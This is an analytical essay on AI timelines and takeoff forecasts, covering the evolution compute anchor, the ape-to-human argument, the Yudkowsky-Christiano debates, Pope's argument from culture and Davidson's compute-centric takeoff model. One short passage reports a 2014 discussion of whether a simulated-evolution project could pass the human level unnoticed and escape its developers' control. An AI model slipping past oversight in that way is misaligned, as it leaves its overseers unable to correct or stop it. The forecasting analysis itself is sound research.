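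A second result concerns whether AI can do the research that makes training more efficient. METR (2026) compared AI agents with human engineers at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people have competed to train in record time. Each additional 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which people become better value than AI agents. After spending more than $10,000 on preliminary runs, it estimated this horizon at between zero and $3,000. Agents may therefore be better value for about the first 1% of improvement, but people are better value beyond that. METR has tried this on only one small problem, but the result is a reason not to infer from long task horizons that AI can already replace researchers.

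### Whether success at this scale refutes 10^41

In the discussion where Erdil raised the problem of evolutionary luck, a critic dismissed the evolution anchor, which ties AI's requirements to evolution's total computation, because it would not have predicted the success of deep learning. The critic argued that forecasters should choose a few simple models that would have predicted AI progress so far. In the critic's own model, an ability becomes feasible once developers can afford the compute to train the smallest part of a brain that does a similar job.

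Erdil answered that the total was an upper bound, so nobody needed to treat it as a central estimate. He also denied that the record was strong evidence against a requirement as high as 10^40 FLOP. Training compute had grown by six or seven orders of magnitude in ten years, and he thought the results left the requirement for AGI mostly uncertain.

10^41 now looks like a much weaker central guess than it did in that exchange. A system trained with the computational equivalent of a few hours of evolution can do skilled work that takes people days. This comparison overstates what training achieved by itself, because language models learn from text that people wrote and so start with some of the results of biological and cultural evolution. Their success is therefore poor evidence about how much computation it would take to rerun evolution from simple nerve nets, but it is good evidence about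 how much engineers need, since engineers can train on that text.

The more surprising this progress would be if 10^41 were about right, the more it should lower the probability of the evolution anchor. Cotra gave the anchor 10%. That falls to about 5% if the abilities of current systems are twice as likely under her other hypotheses, and to about 1% if they are ten times as likely. Erdil could reasonably choose the smaller ratio. The abilities still missing, such as managing research over many months, may be the ones that took natural selection longest to produce, and progress on shorter tasks is weak evidence of how much computation they require.

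The same evidence can't refute 10^41 FLOP as a ceiling. If AGI arrives with 10^33 FLOP, the ceiling will have been correct, but eight orders of magnitude too high to help predict the date. Only a failure to build AGI with about 10^41 FLOP, after a sensible search, would count directly against it, and nobody will be able to run that experiment for decades, if ever. The critic is right that the total is a bad model of AI progress, but Erdil is also right that an upper bound doesn't have to model progress.

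The people most affected are those who accepted only the evolution anchor, and set aside Cotra's anchors that require less computation, because they doubted that neural networks could ever reason in general ways. That doubt is harder to maintain about systems that complete two days of skilled work. They can still hold that something essential is missing. But if they give the anchors they set aside even a one in three chance of being right, most of their probability of transformative AI in the next twenty years will come from those anchors and very little from evolution.

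## What the estimate does to the argument from apes to humans

The evolution anchor counts computation from the first neurons onwards, but the ape-to-human argument starts much later, with apes. The anchor's total matters to that argument only if we can tell how much of it went into the evolution from apes to humans.

### What the last step cost

The following estimate is not Cotra's, although it uses her figures. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago, or 2 × 10^14 seconds. A human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s by Carlsmith's estimate. Early hominids had smaller brains, but that changes the result by a factor of four at most. The number of hominids alive at a time is much less certain. Winfield guessed 1,000 for his lower bound, while Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at under 10^7. Taking 10^5 to 10^6, which is well inside those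 limits, gives

2 × 10^14 s × (10^5 to 10^6) × 10^15 FLOP/s = 2 × 10^34 to 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

| Hominids alive at a time | FLOP in six million years | Share of 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 (Winfield's guess) | 2 × 10^32 | one part in 500 million |
| 10^5 | 2 × 10^34 | one part in 5 million |
| 10^6 | 2 × 10^35 | one part in 500,000 |
| 10^7 (Shulman and Bostrom's limit) | 2 × 10^36 | one part in 50,000 |

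The step from apes to humans therefore used roughly a millionth of the computation in Cotra's count, but took about 1% of the 600 million years since the first neurons.

The last step took 1% of the time but a millionth of the computation because worms far outnumbered hominids. A million hominids would together perform 10^21 FLOP/s, as would a billion animals with brains a thousandth as powerful. If humans' direct ancestors together performed that much at every stage, the last step used 1% of the line's computation, the same as its share of the time. Most of the gap between 1% and a millionth comes from counting worms that left no human descendants.

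### Two readings of a cheap step

People who expect abrupt progress can argue directly from the small share. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay on Yudkowsky's view of intelligence, mentions evolutionary work as one way to measure the distance between minds. By that measure, a chimpanzee is very far from a mouse, and Einstein is very close to an average person. If FLOP measure evolutionary work, humans are also very close to chimpanzees. A project that spread 10^41 FLOP evenly over a year and simulated only hominids at the end would go from apes to humans in the last minute. If it also kept simulating all the worms, that step would take nearly four days.

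Critics of the argument can answer that the step from apes to humans took little compute only because of everything that evolved before it. Selection on hominids started with a brain that could already see, remember and learn from others. AI developers don't build abilities in that order. A language model may write decent code long before it can control a body as well as a mouse does, so it may never reach a point where it has all of an ape's abilities and needs only a small addition to match a human.

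Developers also usually train a larger model from the beginning rather than extend a finished training run by a millionth, so the relevant ratio is between two complete runs. In Cotra's formula for neural networks, training compute grows with the 1.8th power of a model's size, because a larger model needs more operations per second and more data. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and a model larger by that factor needs 7 to 12 times the compute. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, 10.7-fold a year, that increase would take 10 to 13 months. At the 3.6-fold rate that forecasters expected in 2020, it would take 18 to 23 months.

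This calculation assumes that apes and humans differ only in brain size, which is probably too simple. But it estimates the slope without using evolution's total compute. The answer would still be about a year if the worms had performed 10^60 FLOP instead of 10^41, so even an accurate total can't settle an argument about slope.

The fact that the step took little compute does support a claim both sides can accept, that small changes can make an ape-like brain much better at accumulating culture. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* thought this was obvious, since humans exist. It is unclear whether AI developers will find the equivalent changes early, while their systems are still weak, or late, when the same changes would have much larger effects. In the post itself, Ngo criticised Christiano's gradualist reply but wrote that the exercise had moved him only slightly towards expecting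 a very fast takeoff.

### If AI needed a rerun of evolution

Evolution's total compute would matter to takeoff only if developers had to do something like rerun evolution to get human-level AI. Christiano discussed this possibility in a 2014 comment for Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thought it would provide "one of the strongest possible environments for a disruptive technological change".

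He used Bostrom's estimate that rerunning evolution would take 10^30 to 10^40 FLOPSyears (years of work at one FLOP/s). Cotra's later estimate of 10^41 FLOP is about 3 × 10^33 FLOPSyears. A successful rerun might conservatively be worth $500 billion, enough to pay for about 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year, or 10^20 FLOPSyears. That left a gap of 10 to 20 orders of magnitude, and he expected better hardware to close about five of them in 35 years.

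He also saw how the estimate might be far too high. Methods like gradient descent, which evaluate many similar designs at once, could cut it by ten orders of magnitude. Testing each creature for an hour in a well-designed environment, rather than for its whole life, could cut it by another five. Better choices of mutations might cut it by a few more. He thought there was more than a 1% chance that, with a clean theory of evolution and enough motivation, the project would already have been feasible in 2014.

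Christiano didn't explain why a rerun would be so disruptive, but a possible reason can be inferred from his numbers. A rerun that stops halfway produces something like a fish, which has little commercial value. As long as a full rerun costs more than human-level AI is worth, nobody has a reason to start one, and there are no gradually improving products to attract investment or give warning. Once the cost falls below $500 billion, a single project can go from nothing to human level. The cost could also fall suddenly. Better hardware alone would cut it tenfold every seven years, while a better search method that cut it by five orders of magnitude would match 35 years of hardware progress at once.

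If 10^41 FLOP is only an upper bound, far above the compute developers now use, general intelligence could arrive at any point before they reach it, and nothing special has to happen when they do. Developers can sell the weaker systems they build along the way and spend the income on larger ones. Reaching the bound would be disruptive only if general intelligence required close to that much compute and smaller amounts were nearly worthless. This now looks unlikely, because language models were already commercially useful at a tiny fraction of 10^41 FLOP.

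Other members of the reading group discussed whether anyone could control such a project. One thought that selecting creatures by tested intelligence would help, because the developers would always know how intelligent their best one was. Another replied that the simulation might pass the human level before anybody noticed, and that intelligence tests might be too vague for the developers to stop it in time.

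### The 2021 discussions

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in a long online conversation, beginning with Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's 2018 post. They made no real use of evolution's total computation. Yudkowsky mainly objected that Christiano expected a system with 95% of the technology to have at least 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology, he argued, but they don't have spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

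Christiano's post had explained this by pointing out that selection had never favoured usefulness in chimpanzees. Yudkowsky answered that it had never favoured that kind of usefulness in humans either. Selection favoured brains that could chip handaxes and outwit other people, and those brains also turned out to be able to build nuclear plants. Natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes. If humans became competent in so many fields at once, a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee's brain must be enough for all of them.

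This is good evidence that such designs exist. It's weaker evidence that AI developers will reach them suddenly, and Yudkowsky partly conceded this. He agreed that progress towards generality should look at least somewhat different when people aim at it, and he thought systems such as GPT-3 were already broader than an animal at a comparable stage, though much shallower. But he objected that Christiano had no argument for the particular smooth curve he expected.

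Compute entered the discussion as a reason to expect rapid progress after the first general system. Hominids couldn't make a successful brain a hundred times larger, but a developer with a working AI can do so by using a hundred times as many chips, and can run some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky therefore saw no reason it should take five years to get from the first general system to a world-changing one. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, however, a hundredfold increase takes nearly two years. It takes less only if developers have been spending far less than they could afford.

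Christiano thought they would already be spending heavily. He expected AI to add to human research before it could replace it, so total progress would accelerate smoothly. For example, suppose researchers contribute 100 units of progress a year, and AI contributes 10 in the first year and twice as much each year after. The total goes from 110 to 120, 140, 180 and 260, without a jump in the year when AI overtakes people. He suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would total only a year, so his gradual takeoff is still extremely fast by historical standards.

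He compared the process with culture, which he expected to overtake biological evolution when the two were equally fast, not when culture was already infinitely faster. Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history human intelligence had been as fast as natural selection. He preferred the analogy of a nuclear pile, where a small change in how many new neutrons each neutron produces can decide whether the reaction dies out or grows. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 new ones, the number of neutrons falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations, and if they produce 1,001, it grows by about the same factor.

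In a follow-up conversation with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said we know from hominids that progress takes off above some sufficiently high level. Christiano replied that people can measure how well AI makes further AI progress without human input, and that every way of measuring it seemed to imply continuous improvement. He asked why a self-contained group of AIs would make almost no progress and then suddenly a great deal.

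### Cheetahs and robots

The clearest exchange about evolution came in November, when Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to settle what the human case is an analogy for. Yudkowsky described general intelligence as a product, G, that brains make. Animals with a lot of G can build a car and outrun a cheetah, but a little G doesn't help in a race. An investor who wanted fast animals would therefore have kept funding cheetahs until very late, even with the foresight that natural selection lacks. Similarly, companies might invest in specialised robots and neglect the research that leads to general AI, because early general systems make poor robots.

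Christiano accepted much of this as history. He agreed that humans' complete victory over other species looked more like Yudkowsky's picture than his own, though he said humans did have competitors, which were tens of millions of years behind. But he thought the analogy left out the most important stage, in which a mediocre AI helps people improve robots. No early hominid helped natural selection improve cheetahs. He expected mediocre AI to be extremely valuable for research, and to attract huge investment, years before any AI could take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that once AI could replace the people who design robots, the end would be very near or already here.

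Christiano also expected AI to become good at science with far fewer resources than humans or chimpanzees needed, because evolution didn't select for scientific ability. This fits with treating evolution's total compute as an upper bound on what AI would need. But a lower compute requirement doesn't make progress from ape-level to human-level AI more gradual, since dividing the compute needed for both by a million leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

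Shulman added evidence from other animals in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the transcript of another follow-up conversation. The reported correlation between IQ and success at work is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but about 0.2 for simple manual jobs. It is presumably lower still for grazing animals or animals without hands. If it were 0.1 for elephants, an unusually clever elephant would benefit only a sixth as much as an equally unusual scientist. Selection would then do little to improve elephants' brains, even if improvements were easy to find. Hominids may have been the first animals for whom a larger brain was worth the energy it used, which would make the step from apes to humans easy without any special discovery about how to build minds.

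Yudkowsky did not think scale alone would be enough. In a separate conversation with Ngo, he counted GPT-3 as some evidence for a view close to Christiano's, but he wasn't convinced that a model of the same kind with 3 × 10^14 parameters, the size Cotra assumed for a brain-sized network, would perform like a human.

Progress since then has so far favoured Christiano, because the length of task that AI can complete has grown to hours and then days without a leap like the one from apes to humans. But Yudkowsky argued that even progress that comes in jumps must look slow almost all the time, so a few smooth years are only weak evidence against him.

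The discussions also returned to the condition behind Christiano's 2014 comment, a sudden jump in spending. He thought big leaps were likely in areas where few people had worked, such as computer Go. He roughly estimated that Go programs had improved by about 200 Elo points a year and that AlphaZero ended up 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or 16 years of progress at that rate. His best guess was that it arrived about ten years ahead of schedule, and he attributed most of this to the move from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He said his view of general AI would shift towards Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

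### Pope's argument from culture

In a 2023 essay, Pope argues against using human evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden burst of general ability in AI that outpaces alignment methods. The essay won first prize in Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest.

Pope attributes the human jump to the transmission of knowledge. In his account, animals in most species learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and only genetic changes accumulate. Brains learn far faster than genes change, so each generation lost an enormous amount of useful information. Improvements in hominid brains made little difference until culture could carry some of this learning across generations. Progress then became vastly faster, although Pope thinks individual brains had improved smoothly all along.

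If people can share and keep what they learn, their power can rise rapidly without a comparable change in the brain. Timing and population size offer some support for this. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) points out that the leap in human abilities didn't happen shortly after the split from chimpanzees. Seven billion people perform about 2 × 10^32 FLOP a year by Carlsmith's estimate, and at that rate humanity does as much computation in 100 to 1,000 years as hominids did in the whole six million.

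AI development has no similar store of discarded learning, according to Pope. Developers put most of their computation into one large training run, instead of training millions of small models and deleting them. They train each new generation from scratch, but each run is so much larger than the earlier ones that reusing their computation would add little. If each run is ten times the size of the last, all the earlier runs add up to a ninth of the new one. Pope doubts that all the computation OpenAI used to tune GPT-4's design and training matched the computation in the final run. In human evolution, by contrast, he puts the imbalance between lifetime learning and selection at a factor of billions.

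He illustrates the point with a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers still have to worry about fires, but they learn nothing about that risk from this company. If we understand why human capabilities jumped, and the cause is absent from AI, he thinks evolution should play no further part in forecasts of AI progress.

### Replies to Pope

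*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* rejects that last step because explaining one event in human history doesn't make all of evolution irrelevant. By the same standard, forecasters would have to discard nearly every historical comparison, since the mechanism is never exactly the same. This is a fair objection to the word "no" in Pope's title, but it leaves his main claim intact. Anyone who uses the human case to predict a jump still has to name a mechanism that could operate in AI.

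Other critics dispute Pope's biology. One commenter noted that chimpanzees also depend on learned knowledge, since those raised without it apparently die in the wild. If so, culture developed gradually, with no clear starting point. That complicates Pope's account but gives little support to the view that AI takeoff will be abrupt, and the same commenter saw no clear counterpart in language models to the genetic bottleneck.

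A more serious difficulty is that AI may have a smaller version of the bottleneck. Language models can work things out during a task but lose them when it ends, unless someone saves the results and trains on them. In November 2021, two years before Pope's essay was widely discussed, Yudkowsky imagined a laboratory publishing an apparently modest improvement that someone then adapts so that an AI can keep learning while it runs, which had not worked before.

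The size of the jump would depend on how much learning is currently lost. If a developer uses ten times as much computation to run a model as to train it, and each operation could teach the model as much as one in training, then saving all of that learning would multiply the computation used for learning by 11. That could matter a great deal, since it equals about a year of growth in effective compute, but it is far less than a factor of a billion.

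Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still start when AIs contribute more to AI research than people do, or when they begin collecting their own training data, for instance by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and easier to study in advance because developers can experiment with early versions.

Yudkowsky used the ape-to-human argument throughout the 2021 discussions, and the people Pope was answering still relied on it in 2023. By 2026, Yudkowsky's example of a sudden shift was the arrival of long reasoning in AI around 2024. People who expect a fast takeoff can now argue from such developments, and from how much AI speeds up research, without first settling what happened in the evolution from apes to humans.

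## Takeoff forecasts built on training compute

Cotra's report forecasts when the largest project will have enough effective compute to train a transformative model. The forecast leaves out weaker systems, so it would be the same whether a model trained with a tenth of that compute could do most jobs or none. It therefore gives an arrival date for transformative AI but no information about takeoff. A takeoff forecast also needs a compute requirement for some weaker AI and an estimate of how long it takes to get from that AI to a transformative one.

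*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) adds both. Davidson credits many of the core ideas to Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2012 estimate of evolution's compute.

Davidson keeps Cotra's assumption that progress towards general AI can be measured on one scale, effective compute. He assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough for general AI with the algorithms of 2020, if experts had a few years to experiment with it. He also keeps her assumption that algorithms improve gradually and that better ones simply reduce the compute needed. His model does not separately include training data and environments, or a completely new approach to AI.

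His main addition is the help that AI gives to AI research before it can do everything. He also allows for higher spending on the largest training runs and for running the finished models on huge amounts of computing power. Together these changes move the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. He estimates that AI's help alone makes a difference of about six years. In the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter says Cotra's dates were too late mainly because her forecast left out this feedback. But Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that self-improvement had barely begun to have effects when he wrote in 2026, so it can't explain why progress was already ahead of her forecast.

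### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that happens in the brain. A plumber's choice of how to fix a leak counts, but turning the wrench doesn't. Davidson weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means organisations could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they made this a priority. Automating a task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it.

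World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to wages, so automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. Automation of 5% might reflect a single success such as driverless cars, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks and the amount needed for AI that can perform 20% of them. Davidson's best guesses are 10^36 and 10^32 FLOP, which makes the gap

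10^36 / 10^32 = 10^4, or four orders of magnitude.

Davidson derives the figure of 10^36 FLOP from Cotra's median for transformative AI, which was about 10^35 FLOP, adding an order of magnitude because AGI is probably harder. In his simulations, he draws the requirement from her whole distribution, shifted up by the same amount. The evolution anchor is therefore in the upper tail, with a median of about 10^42 FLOP. Cotra also gave a 10% probability to even evolution's compute being too little, which Davidson reduces to 4%.

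The upper tail affects his dates more than his takeoff times. In at least a tenth of the simulations, AI can't automate all cognitive tasks before 2100, and he leaves those runs out when calculating how long takeoff lasts.

### Estimating the gap

Davidson considers any gap from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. When he wrote, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and AI could readily perform very few cognitive tasks. If AGI takes 10^36 FLOP, the gap must therefore be smaller than about 11.5 orders of magnitude. (His summary gives this limit as 7.5, which doesn't follow from the two numbers, and the first part of the full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives 12.) He also doubted that 10^27 FLOP would be enough for 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine.

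Evidence from machine learning suggests a wide gap between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Models of similar size can also differ greatly in how much training they need. AlphaStar had 139 million parameters and the first GPT had 117 million, but AlphaStar's training took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP and GPT's only 10^19. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's and others like GPT's, AI will be able to do some of them long before the rest.

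Comparisons between brains suggest a narrower gap. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software", for a total difference of roughly a factor of ten. The gap in training compute is then two orders of magnitude if compute grows with the square of a model's size, or one if it grows only as fast as the computation a brain performs while learning over a lifetime.

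He tries the same calculation with rats, whose brains have about a hundredth as many synapses as human brains. Allowing for software and for longer human childhoods, he gets a gap of about four to six orders of magnitude. He assumes that a rat's brain would be enough for 20% of cognitive tasks if selection had favoured those tasks. He thinks this is "not crazy", but finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

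His estimate from differences between people is bolder. From three studies, he concludes that a brain 10% larger adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is equivalent to 24 successive increases of 10%:

24 × 4.5 ≈ 110 IQ points.

By this extrapolation, a brain ten times larger would raise IQ from 45 to 155, which Davidson thinks would cross the gap. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, so the gap would again be two orders of magnitude. But the standard deviation of human brain size is only about 10%, so the studies cover just a few of the 24 successive 10% increases that make a brain ten times larger. They also show correlations, and the calculation assumes that larger brains cause the higher scores. Davidson calls the extrapolation heroic.

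All these comparisons between brains leave out how uneven AI's abilities are. A calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do. AI could likewise automate many tasks while still far below the human level on others, which widens the gap. Davidson therefore treats the results from brains as low estimates.

His overall guess of four orders of magnitude depends on how much compute AGI requires. If AGI takes only 10^30 FLOP, he expects a gap of two or three, because AI has already covered much of the range below that. If it takes 10^38 or more, he expects five or six. Human and animal brains help only to estimate the ratio between two levels of ability, and none of this evidence uses evolution's total compute.

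### How fast training compute grows

The speed at which developers cross the gap depends on three quantities:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Effective training compute is the product of spending, hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency, so their continuous growth rates add up. In Davidson's reading of Cotra's forecast, each grows at about 28% a year at first, for a total of 84%, or 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take 11 years at that rate, or 15 at the slower rate that applies once spending reaches Cotra's cap.

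Davidson expects faster growth once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential. He assumes this will happen when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a limit. Total spending on chips doubles about every three years, and research budgets also rise. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers can still increase the largest run's share of chips, and by about 0.4 after that. At these rates, crossing the gap takes about eight years without help from AI.

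Davidson estimated the effect of research spending from past trends. Each time the total ever spent on hardware research doubled, FLOP per dollar doubled about five times. The equivalent figure for software is about 1.25, but much less certain. He based it on the pace of progress on image classifiers, which he roughly halved, as Cotra had done.

### When AI does part of the research

The main model also includes what AI itself contributes. In each time step it runs through the same sequence:

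1. It multiplies the three quantities to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. From this it calculates the share of tasks that AI can perform. In the best-guess case, the share is 20% at 10^32 FLOP and 100% at 10^36.
3. It checks that there is enough computing power to run the AIs in place of people.
4. It combines the work of people and AIs to calculate progress in hardware and software and the growth of the economy.
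5. It uses these results to set the size of the next training run.

If AI automates half the tasks in a research field, people can put all their time into the other half and get twice as much done on each task. Total progress doubles if AI keeps pace on the automated tasks. If AI does far more on those tasks than people used to, Davidson estimates that progress could rise up to eightfold, limited by the tasks people still do.

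Equipment and computing power are also bottlenecks. Without more machines and equipment, even unlimited AGIs would raise world output only about sixfold and speed up hardware research only about a hundredfold. Software research needs computing power for experiments.

The number of AIs is rarely a limit, because a project that can train an AGI with 10^36 FLOP could run about ten trillion copies of it. Davidson suggests developers might use this spare computing power to run weaker models for longer on each problem. In one experiment, generating 100 answers to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks such methods could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000 or more. Including them in the forecast brings the best-guess date forward by about five years.

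### Varying the gap

In a simplified version of the calculation, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, close to Davidson's average for growth without AI's help. A gap of two orders of magnitude then takes four years to cross, and a gap of six takes twelve.

To add feedback, suppose the share of research tasks AI performs, f, rises evenly from 20% to 100% across the gap. If people concentrate on the remaining tasks, progress is 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so each stretch of the gap takes 1 − f times as long. That factor falls evenly from 0.8 to zero and averages 0.4, so crossing the gap takes 40% of the original time.

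| Effective FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | Years without feedback | Years with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | 4.8 |

Feedback also makes takeoff accelerate. With a gap of four, AI takes 2.4 years to go from 20% of tasks to 60%, then 0.8 years to reach 100%.

This version leaves out the bottlenecks and the delay before research spending has an effect. It also overstates the time needed to cross small gaps, because developers can cross the first order of magnitude quickly by moving more of the world's chips into one training run. Davidson estimates that a gap of two orders of magnitude would take two to three years even without feedback. In his full model, feedback shortens takeoff in the medium scenario from 14 years to five, a slightly larger reduction than in the table.

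The table also uses growth rates from before the recent boom. At the 10.7-fold annual growth that Crox reports, developers would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in just under four years without any help from AI.

### The resulting takeoff times

With Davidson's best guess for every input, takeoff lasts about five years. He also ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs, and their median was about three years. One reason for the difference is that he rejected combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. This ruled out many wide gaps and lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The simulations also allow for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

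He then adjusted the results by judgement. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mainly because AI abilities might jump. He also lengthened takeoff overall by about 30%, because it takes time to collect data, deploy AI and move people to other work.

| Length of takeoff | Simulations | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that it is shorter than | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
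| Median | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 10% chance that it is longer than | 12.5 years | 20 years |

These times describe what AI could readily do. Regulation and cautious customers might delay the effects on the economy for years. But the delays might be shorter for more capable AI, in which case many of the effects could arrive close together.

### A high requirement does not make takeoff slow

How long takeoff lasts depends on the gap between the training compute AI needs to do a fifth of cognitive work and the compute needed for AGI, and on how fast that gap is crossed. A large compute requirement for AGI therefore doesn't by itself imply a slow takeoff. Suppose AGI takes 10^41 FLOP. If AI needs 10^39 FLOP to do a fifth of cognitive work, the gap is two orders of magnitude, and takeoff lasts 1.6 years at the growth rates with feedback in the first table. If it needs only 10^32 FLOP, the gap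 is nine orders of magnitude, and takeoff lasts about seven years. The evolution anchor estimates only the compute needed for AGI, so it can't be used to judge which gap is more likely.

In Davidson's simulations, high requirements tend to come with slower takeoffs. A high requirement allows a wider gap, and by the time AI becomes very useful, developers may already be using most of the chips they can get for their largest runs. This tendency depends on his view that a high requirement makes a wide gap more likely.

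For a fixed requirement, AGI arrives sooner with a wider gap even though takeoff lasts longer, because useful AI arrives earlier and has more time to speed up research. AGI dates therefore depend less on the requirement. Davidson compares requirements of 10^33 and 10^39 FLOP, with gaps of three and six. The higher requirement delays AGI by 12 years in his model, from 2038 to 2050, but by 19 years in Cotra's.

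He concludes that the world will probably reach AGI by 2060 unless the requirement is high and the gap is narrow. If both are true, AI would give little help until shortly before it could do everything. A high estimate of evolution's compute could therefore be part of an argument for a late and abrupt takeoff.

### Smooth inputs and sudden abilities

One objection to the whole approach is that a smooth rise in compute may not produce a smooth rise in ability. In Davidson's example, all work consists of 100 small tasks, and each job involves 90 of them. Fitting AI into a job takes effort, so nobody uses it until it can do 80 of the job's 90 tasks. If AI learns the 100 tasks one at a time in random order, a typical job reaches that point only when AI has learned about 89 of them. If AI learned ten tasks a year, it would have almost no effect on jobs for nearly nine years, then take them over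 completely in about a year.

A narrow gap can represent this kind of jump, and Davidson's guess of four orders of magnitude already allows for the difficulty of partial automation. But a narrow gap can't represent a case where one discovery carries AI across a wide gap at once. Davidson finds the specific arguments for such a discontinuity unconvincing, but he puts about a 6% chance on a jump, near the human level, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

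Davidson also replies that takeoff can be very fast without any jump. Christiano had argued in 2018 that before there is an incredibly capable AI, there will be a slightly less capable one that also transforms the world. Davidson agrees, but points out that this doesn't show how much earlier the weaker AI will come, which could be a year or a second. Alexander's review, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski down.

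The reply refutes the view that continuous progress must be slow, but it doesn't support the assumption that progress will be continuous. Davidson chose a smooth curve to relate compute to the share of tasks that AI can perform, with each extra order of magnitude of compute unlocking more tasks than the one before. The smooth takeoffs in his simulations follow partly from that choice, so they aren't evidence against people like Yudkowsky who expect a jump.

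AI took decades to go from the level of human beginners to that of the best players in chess, Go and checkers, which is some reason to doubt a model in which it crosses the range of most human jobs within ten years. Davidson answers that professionals span a much narrower range of skill than all players, amateurs included, and that in those decades AI wasn't speeding up its own development and investment grew more slowly. He still counts the objection among the best arguments for a slow takeoff.

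### Feedback from software alone

Newer takeoff models don't require a count of animals. Forethought, a research organisation that Davidson later joined, studies whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips, through AI improving its own software. Davidson had already worked out the condition for this in his 2023 report.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before. But better software also allows the same chips to run more AI researchers, and their number grows by a factor of 2^r. The next doubling therefore takes

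2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

times as long as the last. With Davidson's central estimate of r = 1.25, this is 0.84, so each doubling is faster than the one before and software improves explosively until it approaches some limit. With r = 0.8, the bottom of his range, it is 1.15, and progress slows down unless developers get more chips. His range extends up to 5, so he thinks acceleration is more likely than not. The calculation leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

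Even the first doubling of software efficiency could be quick. Davidson supposes that by the time AGI exists, a doubling will take about four million years of researchers' work, 100 times as much as when he wrote. If a project can run 100 million AGIs on this, each as productive as a person, the work takes about two weeks, which his report rounds up to a month. This is his main reason for expecting far superhuman AI within a year of AGI.

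How far such an acceleration could go depends on how much software can still improve. Human lifetime learning, which takes about 10^24 FLOP by Cotra's figures, still provides a biological benchmark for this. Davidson's best guess for training AGI with 2020 algorithms is 10^36 FLOP, so software that learned as efficiently as a person would reduce the requirement by twelve orders of magnitude. Software might eventually learn even more efficiently, since nothing suggests that brains are the best possible learners. However, the benchmark leaves out the work of finding a good learning algorithm, which the evolution anchor is meant to include.

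### Investment and the length of tasks

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) concentrates on the economy, combining a compute-based model of AI development with models of automation and economic growth. Davidson had used what he called "hacky assumptions" about how investment would rise after people recognized AI's importance. *GATE* instead calculates investment from conditions within the model and includes a cost for changing it quickly. Users can try different assumptions in an interactive version.

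None of these three parts depends on how much computation evolution performed. A model that links compute to automation still needs an estimate of how much compute full automation takes, which could come from biology. But the biological anchor would then be one adjustable input to a model mainly about the economy.

The AI Futures team, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, uses the length of tasks that AI can complete. According to Alexander, the team guessed that AI will begin serious self-improvement once it can handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months. He warns that the corresponding figure on METR's scale might be quite different.

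METR estimated a task length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If that length doubled every four months, AI would reach tasks of three working weeks after about a year and tasks of three working months after about 20 months. This forecast uses human working time to measure how hard a task is, so it doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computation.

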